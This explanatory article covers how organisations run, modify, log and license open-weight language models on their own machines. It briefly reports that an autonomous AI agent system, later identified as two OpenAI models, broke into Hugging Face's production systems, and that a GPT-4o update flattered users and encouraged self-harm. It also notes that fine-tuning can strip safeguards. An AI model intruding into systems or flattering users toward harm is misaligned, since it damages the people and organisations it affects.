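# Control, modification and auditing of open-weight language models run on private infrastructure

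## What is an open-weight model, and what changes when it runs on private machines?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by calculating with a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Its developer adjusts the weights during training until the model predicts its training text well. Running the finished model is called inference. The software splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses the weights to calculate a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Inference does not change the weights, but someone can change them by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on additional data, for example so that it handles the vocabulary of tax law or answers in Swahili.

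An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download. The developer is the organisation that trained and released it. An operator is an organisation that runs a copy on private infrastructure, meaning computers it owns or leases and administers itself. Anyone who changes the weights after release is a modifier, and the result is a derivative. The operator and modifier are often the same organisation, but an operator can also download a derivative that a stranger made. Most developers add safeguards against harmful output. Some are in the weights, as a trained tendency to refuse certain requests, and others are separate programs that check the model's input or output.

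### Open weights and open source

Most of these models are not fully open source, although people often call them that. Someone who has only the weights can run and alter the model, but would also need the training data and training code to repeat the training or check what text went into it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, makes this distinction and treats openness as a spectrum. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the definition kept by the Open Source Initiative, a standards body for open-source software. None of the sixteen included the data recipe that the definition asks for. Some developers do release more. A Swiss public consortium, for example, published the weights, data and training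 code of a national model.

A developer can publish a model's weights and still attach conditions through the licence. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did this with Kimi K3 in July 2026. Its licence requires some large businesses that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement first. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, credits Moonshot with consistently writing "open weight" rather than "open source".

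### One request, two routes

Suppose a hospital clerk pastes in a patient's discharge letter and asks for a summary.

If the hospital uses the developer's hosted service, the letter leaves the hospital's network and goes to the developer's servers under the hospital's account. A filter may check the text before it reaches the model, and another may check the answer on the way out. The developer can log the exchange and close the account if the logs show a pattern of abuse. The weights stay with the developer and are never held by the hospital, so if the model has a fault, the developer can patch or replace it on its own servers, and customers get the new version without doing anything. The developer can also withdraw the model.

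If the hospital runs an open-weight model on its own cluster, the letter travels over the internal network to machines that already have the weights loaded. The developer receives nothing and cannot tell that anyone sent a request. No log exists unless the hospital keeps one, and there is no account to ban. The hospital decides whether to run any filter the developer published with the model and whether to install patches, which come as new downloads. If the developer regrets the release, it can take down its download page, but the hospital still has its copy. Only the safeguards trained into the weights come with the files, and the hospital has the technical ability to train them away.

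*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI also released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month when the paper appeared. If the same fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could not have recalled the downloaded copies.

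Whoever runs the machines can take over most of these controls. The hospital can log every request, suspend a clerk's access and install stricter filters than the developer used. Hosting companies can also download the weights and sell access to the model, so not every user runs it privately. On the day Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, Willison counted seven companies already offering it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. Those companies, rather than the developer, can keep logs and close their customers' accounts.

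### How much hardware the largest models need

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the launch announcement, the weights use a compressed format with 4 bits, or half a byte, per number. That gives

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes (TB).

The files Moonshot published come to 1.56 TB. They would be smaller if Moonshot had compressed every component, but it left some uncompressed, including the attention layers and the image encoder, according to SemiAnalysis. At 16 bits per number, a common format for training, the same model would take 5.6 TB.

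For a model to run at a useful speed, its weights have to fit in the memory of the accelerators, the chips (mostly graphics processors, or GPUs) that do the arithmetic. Kimi K3 is a "mixture of experts" model. Most of its weights are divided into 896 blocks, and each token passes through only 16 of them. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, gives the number of parameters active at any one step as 104 billion, under 4% of the total. Using so few at a time greatly reduces the arithmetic but barely reduces the memory needed, because the next token may need a different 16 blocks.

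An Nvidia H200, a common data-centre GPU, has 141 gigabytes (GB) of memory. A typical server holds eight of them, or 1,128 GB, which is too little for Kimi K3. Twelve cards would be just enough to hold the model's files, but it also needs working memory for the conversations in progress. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, put the total at around 20% more than the weights alone, or about 1.87 TB for Kimi K3, which takes fourteen cards. In practice that means two servers with a fast link between them, because the chips in both have to exchange results for every token.

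A user who tried this posted the measurements on Moonshot AI's page for the model. Each of the sixteen H200s held 102.75 GB of weights. The memory set aside for conversations had room for about 309,000 tokens, less than a third of the million the model can accept in one request. With 54 requests running at once, the cluster produced about 147 tokens a second in total, and that figure was still rising as requests were added.

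Newer chips have more memory, so a single server can be enough. *Kimi K3*, a set-up guide for the model-serving program vLLM, lists a minimum of eight Nvidia GB300 GPUs, and several servers for real production traffic. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators for efficiency. Solaiman and colleagues give an early-2025 price of about $32,000 per H200, so sixteen H200s alone would cost about $512,000. The cloud company Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 older H100 cards at a "spot" rental price of $64 an hour for the whole set, or about $560,000 a year if run around the clock.

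Changing the weights can take far more memory than running them. For Llama 3.1 405B, an earlier open-weight model from Meta, Solaiman and colleagues give 810 GB to load the model at 16 bits and 3.25 TB to fine-tune all of it. If Kimi K3 needed the same memory per parameter, full fine-tuning would take around 22 TB, or about 160 H200s. (Cheaper methods train only a small set of numbers, sometimes at a cost in quality.)

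So "anyone can run it" describes the legal position better than the practical one. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish what is available from what is accessible. This difference applies mostly to the most capable models; some small models run on a personal computer. Mozilla found that the best open model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top score on a widely used capability index, and the best that fits on a single GPU scored twenty-three points below it.

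### Owned, leased and rented machines

Private infrastructure can include hardware that the operator does not own. An operator that owns its machines, whether it keeps them in its own building or in rented data-centre space, decides who can touch them and what connects to them. A provider that leases single-tenant machines owns and houses the equipment but reserves whole servers for one customer. No other customer's software runs on those servers, though the provider's staff can still reach them. A rented cloud machine is usually virtual, which means it uses a share of a physical computer and runs on software that the cloud company administers. Other customers sometimes use the same computer.

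Each of these cases counts as private infrastructure because the operator chooses the weights, the serving software, the filters and the logs. The cases differ in how much the operator has to trust somebody else. A managed service, in which another company runs the model and the customer only sends requests, is not private infrastructure, even if the model is open-weight and the servers are dedicated to one customer.

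### Why organisations run their own models

The most obvious reason to run a model on private machines is confidentiality. F5 Labs, the research arm of a security vendor, points out that data sent to a hosted service leaves the customer's network even if the contract forbids the provider to retain it. That alone rules out hosted services for some health, defence and financial records. An operator that runs the model privately has to secure the servers itself, which not everyone does well. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 26% named security, privacy or compliance as an obstacle to using open models, almost as many as the 27% who named the cost of infrastructure.

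Running a model privately can cost more or less than using a hosted service. A hosted service charges per token, while a cluster costs the same whether busy or idle, so F5 Labs recommends private operation for heavy, steady, predictable workloads. In the H200 measurements, the two servers produce 147 tokens a second, or about 530,000 an hour. Moonshot charges about $8 for that much output on its own service ($15 per million tokens, with a further charge for input). Half a million dollars' worth of cards will not pay for itself at that rate. An operator would need newer chips, much better use of the old ones, or a smaller model.

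Many find customisation a stronger argument. An operator with the weights can fine-tune them on its own records without showing those records to a supplier. Amazon (2026), which released an open-weight model called Ergo on 1 December, reports that its customers wanted to do this and to have the option of using their own hardware. Tse and colleagues add that models can be customised for languages and specialised professional tasks that a large developer might not prioritise.

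Running a downloaded copy also makes the operator independent of the supplier. A provider can retire a hosted model or change it without notice, and software that depended on the old behaviour may stop working. A downloaded copy stays the same until the operator changes it. Governments can also interrupt a hosted service. Wallstreetcn's *刚刚OpenRouter发布2026最值得关注的“开源F4* (2026) reports that a US export rule in June 2026 led Anthropic to cut off much overseas access to two of its Claude models, which made the open-weight GLM 5.2 more attractive to firms that wanted continuity.

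A month later, Hugging Face, which runs a vast public repository of models and datasets, used GLM 5.2, a model from Z.AI, to investigate a security breach. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company's production systems. Staff had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder and wanted language models to reconstruct the order of events, find which credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. They first tried leading hosted models, but the work meant submitting large quantities of real attack commands, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM 5.2 on Hugging Face's own infrastructure. By the company's account, the analysis took hours rather than the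 usual days, and neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in it left the company's environment.

The obstacle was the filtering, which a developer controls on a hosted service but not on private machines. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident. It adds that this is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. The company did not yet know which model had driven the attack, and it considered an open-weight model without restrictions one possibility. That guess was wrong. OpenAI announced the following week that the intruders were two of its own models (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*). This is the experience of one company that had GPUs and specialist staff, and a hospital in the same position might have had neither.

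### The leading models in late 2026

Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, a curated index, lists 817 open-weight models from 270 organisations, but few are near the front of the field. Moonshot's Kimi family leads with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as Kimi K3 with substantially more training. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the weights appeared on Hugging Face in early November. The other main Chinese families are Z.AI's GLM (now at 5.3), DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash headed Brand and Lambert's October survey, *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (2026). Amazon's Ergo leads the American models, which also include Nvidia's Nemotron and Google's Gemma, and Mistral produces open-weight models in France.

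Operators still cannot download the best model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177 days behind. The real gap may be wider, because developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

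## Who holds the weights on a private cluster, and who may change or watch the model?

Several parties usually handle an open-weight model's weights before anyone on a private cluster uses the model. The developer uploads the weights to a public repository. The operator downloads them, perhaps onto machines owned by another company, and may pay a contractor to install or adapt the model. End users, such as a hospital clerk, normally don't handle the weights. They use an application that sends text to the model and displays the reply.

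A developer has the most control just before it publishes the weights. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Once the weights are public, a developer can only post new versions or warnings on its own page.

### What a repository can take down

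Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models, according to *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026), which also quotes an analyst who considers the site the practical route to an open-weight model for most businesses. Anyone can read a public repository there, but only the owner, or members of the owner's organisation, can change the files. Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) also allow the company to remove content at any time, at its sole discretion, if it has a concern about that content. ConductAtlas (2026), an archive of companies' terms, found the same clause in May 2026.

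Hugging Face also has milder options when users flag a model as high-risk. According to its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, it may consider making the model less visible on the site, or asking the owner to restrict access or make the model private. The company has not always been consistent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that it took down several models that imitated the Chinese president singing, while similar models of President Biden stayed up.

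None of these measures affects copies elsewhere. When a user closes an account, Hugging Face promises to try to delete that user's repositories within 90 days, but not copies made by other users. In 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors. Its users downloaded the models and reuploaded them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

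A repository has much more control over tools that run on its own servers. In July 2026 the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) published a letter to Hugging Face about Spaces, a feature that lets visitors use models in a web browser. The letter cited a test in which seven of nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces readily altered a picture of a woman to remove her clothes. Hugging Face can shut down a Space, but anyone who has the underlying weights can still run them.

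These powers may soon belong to Nvidia, a chip company that agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face. The purchase is expected to close in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026). Stan (2026) writes in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that the US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI.

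An operator can keep a spare copy of every model it depends on, so that it can replace the files after a disk failure even if the public page has disappeared. An operator that stores its own derivatives on Hugging Face has more to lose. ConductAtlas recommends regular backups because the site's content policy does not specify whether users get notice before an account suspension.

### Who can do what to the running copy

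The table shows what each party can technically do to the copy on a private cluster, though contracts and internal rules may forbid much of it.

| Party | Read the weights | Alter them | Replace them | Delete them | See the operator's logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Has the original | No | No, but can publish a new version | No | Only if the operator shares them |
| Public repository | Has its own copy | No | No | No | No, but can record downloads |
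| Operator's storage administrator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | If they are on the same storage |
| Operator's serving administrator | Yes | In memory, or by adding an adapter | Yes, by loading other files | Only with write access to storage | Yes |
| Whoever runs the deployment process | Usually | Yes, at the next release | Yes, at the next release | Often | Often |
| Hardware landlord | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Yes, by wiping or withdrawing machines | Possibly |
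| Contractor | If its account allows | If its account allows | If its account allows | If its account allows | If its account allows |
| End user | No | No | No | No | Their own conversations at most |

A model that an operator has fine-tuned on its own records may reproduce parts of them, so a copy of that model can leak confidential data even if anyone can download the original weights. A contractor that does the fine-tuning on its own machines will still have a copy when the contract ends, unless the operator makes it delete the files. The landlord's entries are marked "possibly" because what the landlord can do depends on encryption and other protections in the hardware.

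### Why administrators have the real control

The people who administer the storage, the serving software and the deployment process determine what runs, even if the operator has named a senior manager as the model's owner. Weights are ordinary files on a disk. When serving software such as vLLM starts, it loads the weights into GPU memory from a folder named in its settings. Someone who can write to that folder can replace the files, and someone who can edit the settings can point the software to a different folder. Either change takes effect at the next restart.

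The deployment process is the automated sequence that copies approved software onto the servers and restarts them. It can change the files and the setting, and it often runs under an account with wider permissions than any employee has. Anyone who can edit its scripts can use those permissions. A rule that only the data science team may change the model is therefore hard to enforce if every infrastructure engineer can edit the scripts.

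The serving software also depends on drivers, libraries and other programs from outside the organisation. In the podcast episode *How using open weight models can blow up in your face*, Wilson and a guest discuss how each brings its own supply-chain risks.

### How the model can change while its file stays the same

The simplest way to change a model's behaviour is to edit the system prompt, a block of instructions that the application places before the user's text. The model processes both together. With the same weights, a model might answer only questions about mortgages under one system prompt and draft legal letters under another.

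An adapter goes deeper. It is a small set of additional weights that a modifier trains while leaving the base model's weights fixed. In the most common type, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the software takes a table of weights W from the base model and in effect calculates with

W′ = W + BA

where B and A are two narrow tables from the adapter. Suppose W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67 million numbers. If B has 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns, they contain 262,144 numbers between them, about 0.4% as many as W. Multiplying B by A gives a full-sized table, so a small adapter can still shift every number in W.

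The software can leave W unchanged in memory and add the adapter's contribution while it handles a request, so two users can get different behaviour from the same copy of the base model at the same moment. A nightly check of the base file won't detect changes to the adapters, system prompts, filter settings or chat template, a small file that arranges a conversation into the format the model expects. An operator that wants to control behaviour has to approve and record the whole combination of base model and these other components.

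### A sound process for changes

Most of the procedures software teams already use for this kind of control also work for models. The operator first downloads one exact version from the developer's own account, because someone may have modified a copy from elsewhere, and then checks the developer's signature. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026) describes guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA that puts this check before any testing, since testing a model's behavior cannot establish which model it is. If the developer has not signed the files, the guidance is to record their integrity as an open risk. The file format also matters, because some older formats can contain code that runs when the file is opened. Hugging Face designed Safetensors to store weights without that danger, as NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*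 mentions.

The verified files go into a model registry, an internal catalogue that records where each version came from, who added it, how it performed in tests and which applications use it. The cluster loads models only from the registry, never directly from the internet. Commercial products can store the files; JFrog's *Hugging Face Repositories* documents one that connects to Hugging Face's own tools. Hugging Face also sells private repositories with single sign-on, audit logs and control over access tokens, but using them adds another company to the chain of custody.

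Whoever writes a change to the model should not be able to approve it. Banks have long applied this rule to large payments, where one employee enters the payment and another releases it. The software has to enforce the rule, because a written policy will not stop an engineer who has both permissions and is short of time. The approver also has to understand the change well enough to know when to refuse it, which is hard to arrange when only two or three people in the organisation know the model.

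Before approval, the operator tests the new version and the current one on the same questions and compares the results against limits set in advance. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so one run is not enough. The tests should include requests that the model ought to refuse, because a team that tests only the task it cares about would miss weakened safeguards. According to Markovic, Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its safeguards without reducing its performance on ordinary tasks.

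When the approver accepts the change, the deployment process signs the complete release: the base version, adapter, system prompt, chat template, filter settings and serving software. The servers run only releases with a valid signature, and the people who write changes cannot access the signing key. The previous release stays in the registry so that the operator can roll back to it. A rollback should restore the whole release, since an old adapter and a new system prompt may never have been tested together.

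The two-person rule needs an exception for emergencies. If the model starts giving out customers' addresses at three in the morning, the engineer on duty should be able to act alone to switch it off or return to the last approved release, and explain the decision afterwards. Neither action introduces anything new, so allowing it carries little risk.

### A bank with one base model and five adapters

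Suppose a bank runs a base model with 70 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, the parameters take 140 GB. Five departments (complaints, lending, fraud, legal and the staff help desk) each have an adapter of about 0.5 GB. Five separately fine-tuned models would take 700 GB, while the base model and its adapters take less than 143 GB.

The infrastructure team looks after the base model. Each department can propose changes to its own adapter and system prompt, and a model risk team that reports to none of them approves or rejects the proposals.

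The lending department changes its rules, and a data scientist there trains version 7 of the lending adapter. A reviewer from model risk tests versions 6 and 7 on the same 400 questions. Version 6 gets 12 wrong and version 7 gets 20 wrong, so the error rate seems to have risen from 3% to 5%. But if the two versions were equally good and their errors were independent, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in seven. The reviewer asks for another 2,000 questions. If the rates were really 3% and 5%, the versions would make about 60 and 100 errors, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. They actually make 61 and 66, and the reviewer approves version 7.

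The release affects only the lending department. If loan officers find a problem, the bank can restore version 6 with its old system prompt without changing anything for the other four departments.

Replacing the base model is much harder. Each adapter is a correction to one particular set of weights and may give poor results when added to another. To adopt an improved base from the developer, the bank has to retrain and retest all five adapters. It can keep both bases running and move one department at a time, but the two bases alone take 280 GB of memory. The infrastructure team can also alter the behaviour of all five applications by changing the base, so the bank should require every department to sign off first.

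Sharing a base model also creates an access problem. Each request names an adapter, and the software in front of the model has to check that the user is allowed to use it. Without that check, an employee on the help desk could send questions to the fraud adapter and perhaps get details of the investigations in its training data.

### What the operator can log

An operator can record the full text of every request and reply, the sender, the time, the model release used, the tools the model called and the filter results. Using these records well is harder than collecting them. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-4, lists the obstacles found through a review of 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants.

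Monitoring can be divided into six categories. An operator can study five of them on its own cluster: whether the system still works as intended, whether the infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with the system, whether it resists attack and misuse, and whether it follows the rules that apply to it. The sixth, large-scale effects on society, is mostly beyond what a single organisation can study.

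One obstacle is that records are scattered. A single question may pass through a login service, an input filter, a document search, two GPU servers and an output filter, each with its own log. The operator may be unable to reconstruct what happened unless every log identifies the request by the same number. Privacy is another obstacle, because the hospital's logs would contain discharge letters. The hospital would need to protect the logs as it does patient records and limit how long it keeps them. Workshop participants also asked how to monitor a model on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the outside. Commercial monitoring services that rely on receiving data over the internet will not work there.

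Even if the weights stay the same, the model's answers can get worse as the questions change. For example, the bank might introduce a type of mortgage that isn't in the lending adapter's training data. To notice the decline, the bank needs examples with known correct answers, which Rao and colleagues found are often late, expensive or unavailable. Staff can check a sample of answers by hand and another model can score the rest, but someone then has to check that model's scores.

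Logs also have to be protected from the administrators whose actions they record, because someone who can both replace the model and edit the log can hide the replacement. The operator can copy each entry to storage that a different team controls, where the serving administrators can add entries but not change or delete them. Even a complete log misses some of the organisation's AI use, because employees may put work questions to an outside service through personal accounts.

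### What separate filters add

Guard models, the filters that check requests and replies, are usually smaller models that classify text. Tse and colleagues observe that anyone with the weights can easily disable such a filter, but that it still prevents accidental misuse and deters unsophisticated users. On a private cluster it can do more, because the clerk has no access to the weights and can reach the model only through the application. The clerk therefore cannot remove the filter, although the serving administrator can.

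Filters produce false alarms, and when misuse is rare, most alarms are false. Suppose a hospital's staff send 20,000 requests a day, of which 20 break its rules. A filter that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate requests would raise about 218 alarms, of which only 18 would be real. Somebody has to read all 218, or the hospital has to let the filter block legitimate work about 200 times a day. The operator can adjust the threshold or exempt a team that has to handle alarming material, as Hugging Face's investigators had to when they analysed attack commands. Changing the filter can take minutes, while retraining and retesting the model might take weeks.

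### Why fixes do not arrive, and who hears about failures

If a developer discovers that its model gives dangerous advice about a common drug, it can publish corrected weights, but it has no complete list of operators because many of them got their copies from somebody else. Each operator has to notice the announcement, download the new version, repeat its tests and, like the bank, redo its adapters. Tse and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees operators will do this, and that a flaw in a widely used base model can cause the same failure in many applications.

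Ordinary software has a similar problem, but a security patch may change only a few lines of code, while new weights can alter the answers to questions unrelated to the fault. An operator whose system works well therefore has a sensible reason to wait, even though the fault remains. In the meantime, the operator can block the topic with a filter or add a warning to the system prompt.

When a model fails on a private cluster, its developer and the other operators of the same model learn of the failure only if somebody tells them. The failure usually comes to light when a user complains or someone reads the logs. Participants in NIST's workshops said that organisations have little incentive to report incidents, and that it is unclear where to report bad model behaviour as opposed to a conventional security flaw. Rao and colleagues cite research that found that no central body receives reports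 and that each incident database uses its own criteria. The logs that would explain a failure may contain personal data that the operator cannot legally share without consent.

Developers can look for indirect signs of misuse by studying abuse of similar hosted models, testing derivatives that people post publicly and joining schemes for sharing warnings. Tse and colleagues recommend these methods but accept that a gap in monitoring remains.

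The workshops did not settle who is responsible for fixing incidents. On a private cluster, only the operator can stop or change its copy of the model, so it needs a named person who can do so at any hour and a list of whom to inform, including the developer and any contractor that built an adapter. The operator may also have to bear the cost of an incident. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide by the law firm Cooley, warns that an operator running its own model may have no provider to indemnify it for harmful or inaccurate output. Cooley recommends human review, documentation and technical checks.

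### How many operators work this way?

The available survey evidence does not show how many organisations separate the people who write changes to a model from those who approve them, or how many could restore an earlier release. Mozilla's survey covered developers' obstacles to using open models, and NIST's workshops collected opinions rather than rates. One workshop participant said that many organisations do not monitor whether people fine-tune models to produce child sexual abuse material and other prohibited content. Maor (2026) argues in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* that many organisations are adopting open-weight models without addressing the risks, which is plausible but is a commentator's judgement.

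Adoption is easier to measure. Gillin cites figures from the software company Vercel showing that open-weight models' share of traffic through its AI gateway rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. But these figures are weak evidence about private clusters, because requests that stay inside a cluster never pass through the gateway.

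## What does the licence let an operator change?

An operator needs permission to retrain a model, at least if somebody owns rights in the weights, and the developer gives that permission in a licence. Most operators may fine-tune an open-weight model and run the result on their own machines without paying anyone. The licence conditions mainly apply when people outside the organisation use the model or receive a copy, although a few licences also restrict private use.

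### Six licences

MIT and Apache 2.0 are standard software licences that many developers now apply to weights. MIT lets anyone use, change, sell and pass on the material if they keep the copyright notice and the licence text with every copy. DeepSeek (2026) applies it to the weights and code of its V4 models, while separate terms govern its hosted service. Z.AI's model card for *GLM-5* also lists MIT. Apache 2.0 includes a patent licence and requires anyone who distributes a changed version to mark the files they changed. OpenAI chose it for gpt-oss, and *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that a government can therefore run those models on a classified network without negotiating a usage policy.

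Other developers write their own licences. Those from Meta, Moonshot and MiniMax set commercial conditions. A responsible-AI licence, or RAIL, has few commercial conditions but lists forbidden uses. BigScience, a research collaboration, wrote an early RAIL for its language model BLOOM.

| Licence | Internal use | Modification | Redistribution | Hosting for others | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
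| MIT (DeepSeek V4, GLM-5) | Free | Free | Free | Free | Licence notice in copies |
| Apache 2.0 (gpt-oss) | Free | Free | Free, with changed files marked | Free | Licence and notices in copies |
| Kimi K3 | Free | Free | Free | Some large businesses need an agreement | Licence notice in copies; "Kimi K3" on the screen of very large products |
| Llama 4 | Free for most, under a use policy; not for EU-based organisations | Allowed; the modifier owns its changes | Allowed, with a copy of the licence | Allowed on the same terms | "Built with Llama"; names of distributed derivatives begin with "Llama" |
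| MiniMax M3 | Free if non-commercial | Free if non-commercial | Free if non-commercial | Notice to MiniMax, or its authorisation above $20 million a year | "Built with MiniMax M3" for commercial use |
| BLOOM RAIL | Allowed, except forbidden uses | Same | Must pass the forbidden uses on | Same as redistribution | Notices in copies |

The entries for Llama 4 come from the licence text in Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E* (2025). A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model must ask for a separate licence. Meta measures this once, so a company that grows past the limit later is not affected. Beyond what the table suggests, the naming rule also covers a different model that somebody trains on Llama's outputs and then distributes.

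Under the Llama 4 use policy, Meta does not license the multimodal models to people or companies based in the European Union, according to the copy in ScanCode LicenseDB, a public database of licence texts. All Llama 4 models are multimodal, meaning they accept images as well as text, so a hospital in Lyon has no licence to run one, even on a machine with no network connection.

MiniMax's licence is the hardest to apply to private use. The *MiniMax Community License* (2026), which covers M3, allows free non-commercial use. Commercial users have to display the model's name and send the company a one-time notice, or get written authorisation if the products and services concerned earn more than $20 million a year. Commercial use includes deploying a fine-tuned copy "for any commercial purpose", so a factory that fine-tunes M3 to answer its own engineers' questions might count as a commercial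 user even though it sells nothing that contains the model. One user on MiniMax's page complained that on a strict reading almost everything needs permission. M3's terms are still looser than those for the earlier M2.7, which prohibited all commercial use without prior authorisation.

A revenue limit can also rule out internal use. The licence for Devstral 2, a coding model by Mistral, gives no rights to a company with more than $20 million in monthly revenue, even for derivatives that the company gets from somebody else (quoted in Willison, 2026, *7 posts tagged "janky-licenses"*).

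RAILs instead restrict what a model can be used for. BLOOM's licence forbids using the model to give medical advice or interpret medical results, so no hospital, whatever its size or revenue, could fine-tune it to explain blood tests to patients.

The same weights can also come with different terms depending on where the operator gets them. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* (2026) lists NVIDIA's model agreement as the governing terms and the MIT licence as additional information. An operator that wants only the MIT conditions can download the files from DeepSeek instead.

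### The Kimi K3 terms

Moonshot AI lets anyone use, modify, fine-tune, sell and sublicense Kimi K3, and then adds two conditions for large businesses.

The first concerns "Model as a Service", the licence's term for giving a third party access to a language model, for inference or fine-tuning, in a way that lets them exercise meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. The typical case is selling access through an API, an interface that other companies' software can call. A product that uses the model only inside specific features does not count, and neither does a service that only relays requests to a model hosted elsewhere. If a company or any of its affiliates runs a Model as a Service business, and their combined revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 consecutive months, the company must sign an agreement with Moonshot before using K3 or a derivative for any commercial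 purpose.

The $20 million threshold applies to the group's total revenue, not just its revenue from models. The definition also covers access to any language model, not just K3. So a company that sells access only to other models seems to need an agreement before it builds K3 into a commercial product. The blog Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low", since almost all the cloud platforms that resell models exceed it.

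The second condition requires a commercial product or service that uses K3 or a derivative to display "Kimi K3" prominently in its user interface if it has more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Because the revenue threshold is monthly, it is equivalent to $240 million a year, much higher than the threshold in the first condition. Moonshot has had a similar display clause since Kimi K2 in July 2025, but the agreement for hosts is new with K3.

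Neither condition applies to internal use, which the licence defines as any use that does not make the model, its outputs or its underlying capabilities available to third parties. Anyone who uses K3 through Moonshot's own products or its certified partners is also exempt. A bank that drafts letters to customers with K3 does not qualify for the internal-use exemption. Its customers never use the model, but they receive its outputs. This matters only if the bank is large enough for one of the two conditions to apply.

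### Three invented operators

A pump manufacturer with revenue of $3 billion a year fine-tunes K3 on its maintenance manuals to make an assistant that only its own engineers use. This is internal use, so the manufacturer needs no agreement, does not have to display anything, and can keep the derivative secret. If it later offers the assistant to independent repair shops, the exemption ends. The assistant would probably count as a feature of a product rather than Model as a Service, so the manufacturer would only have to check whether the repair service is big enough for the display duty to apply.

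An accounting-software company that earns $25 million a month from one product might add a panel in which a fine-tuned K3 explains invoices. Customers could type questions, but the model would work only within that feature, so the company would not be selling Model as a Service. It would have to show "Kimi K3" in the interface, because the product earns more than $20 million a month. If the company instead sold the panel as a separate add-on that earns $2 million a month, it might argue that only the add-on's revenue counts. That argument could work, because the licence does not define "product".

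Suppose a regional cloud company has annual revenue of $35 million, including $1 million from selling access to models. It must have an agreement with Moonshot before it offers K3, because all of its revenue counts. A start-up with total revenue of $5 million could offer the same service without an agreement. If a large telecoms group bought the start-up, the group's revenue would count too, and the start-up would need one. The cloud company can still use K3 to help its own programmers without an agreement, since that is internal use.

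According to Interconnected, signing such an agreement may also expose a US host to regulation. A government can more easily prohibit a commercial contract with a Chinese company than the download of a public file.

### Does copyright protect weights?

All these conditions depend on the developer having rights in the weights, but no court has settled whether copyright protects weights. Chae, Kim and colleagues consider it unlikely because copyright requires a human author (*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, 2026).

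In 2025, a US federal appeals court confirmed that copyright requires a human author in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about a picture whose owner had named a machine as its only author. The court did not consider model weights, but its reasoning might extend to them. Moonshot's engineers chose the training data and wrote the training program, but the program calculated all of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights.

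Developers can answer that copyright protects many works produced by machines. A compiler, for example, is a program that turns the source code programmers write into the binary file a computer runs. In *Apple v. Franklin* (1983), another US appeals court held that copyright protects the binary file as well. Training a model also takes many human decisions, such as which texts to include, how to weight them and which answers to reward.

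I don't think the compiler comparison works well, because a compiler translates something a person wrote and the programmer's expression survives in the result, whereas nobody wrote the model beforehand. The human decisions are a better argument for copyright, but they may only give the developer copyright in the dataset, just as an editor can have rights in an anthology. The cost of training doesn't support a copyright claim either, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 1991, in a case about a telephone directory, that effort alone does not earn copyright.

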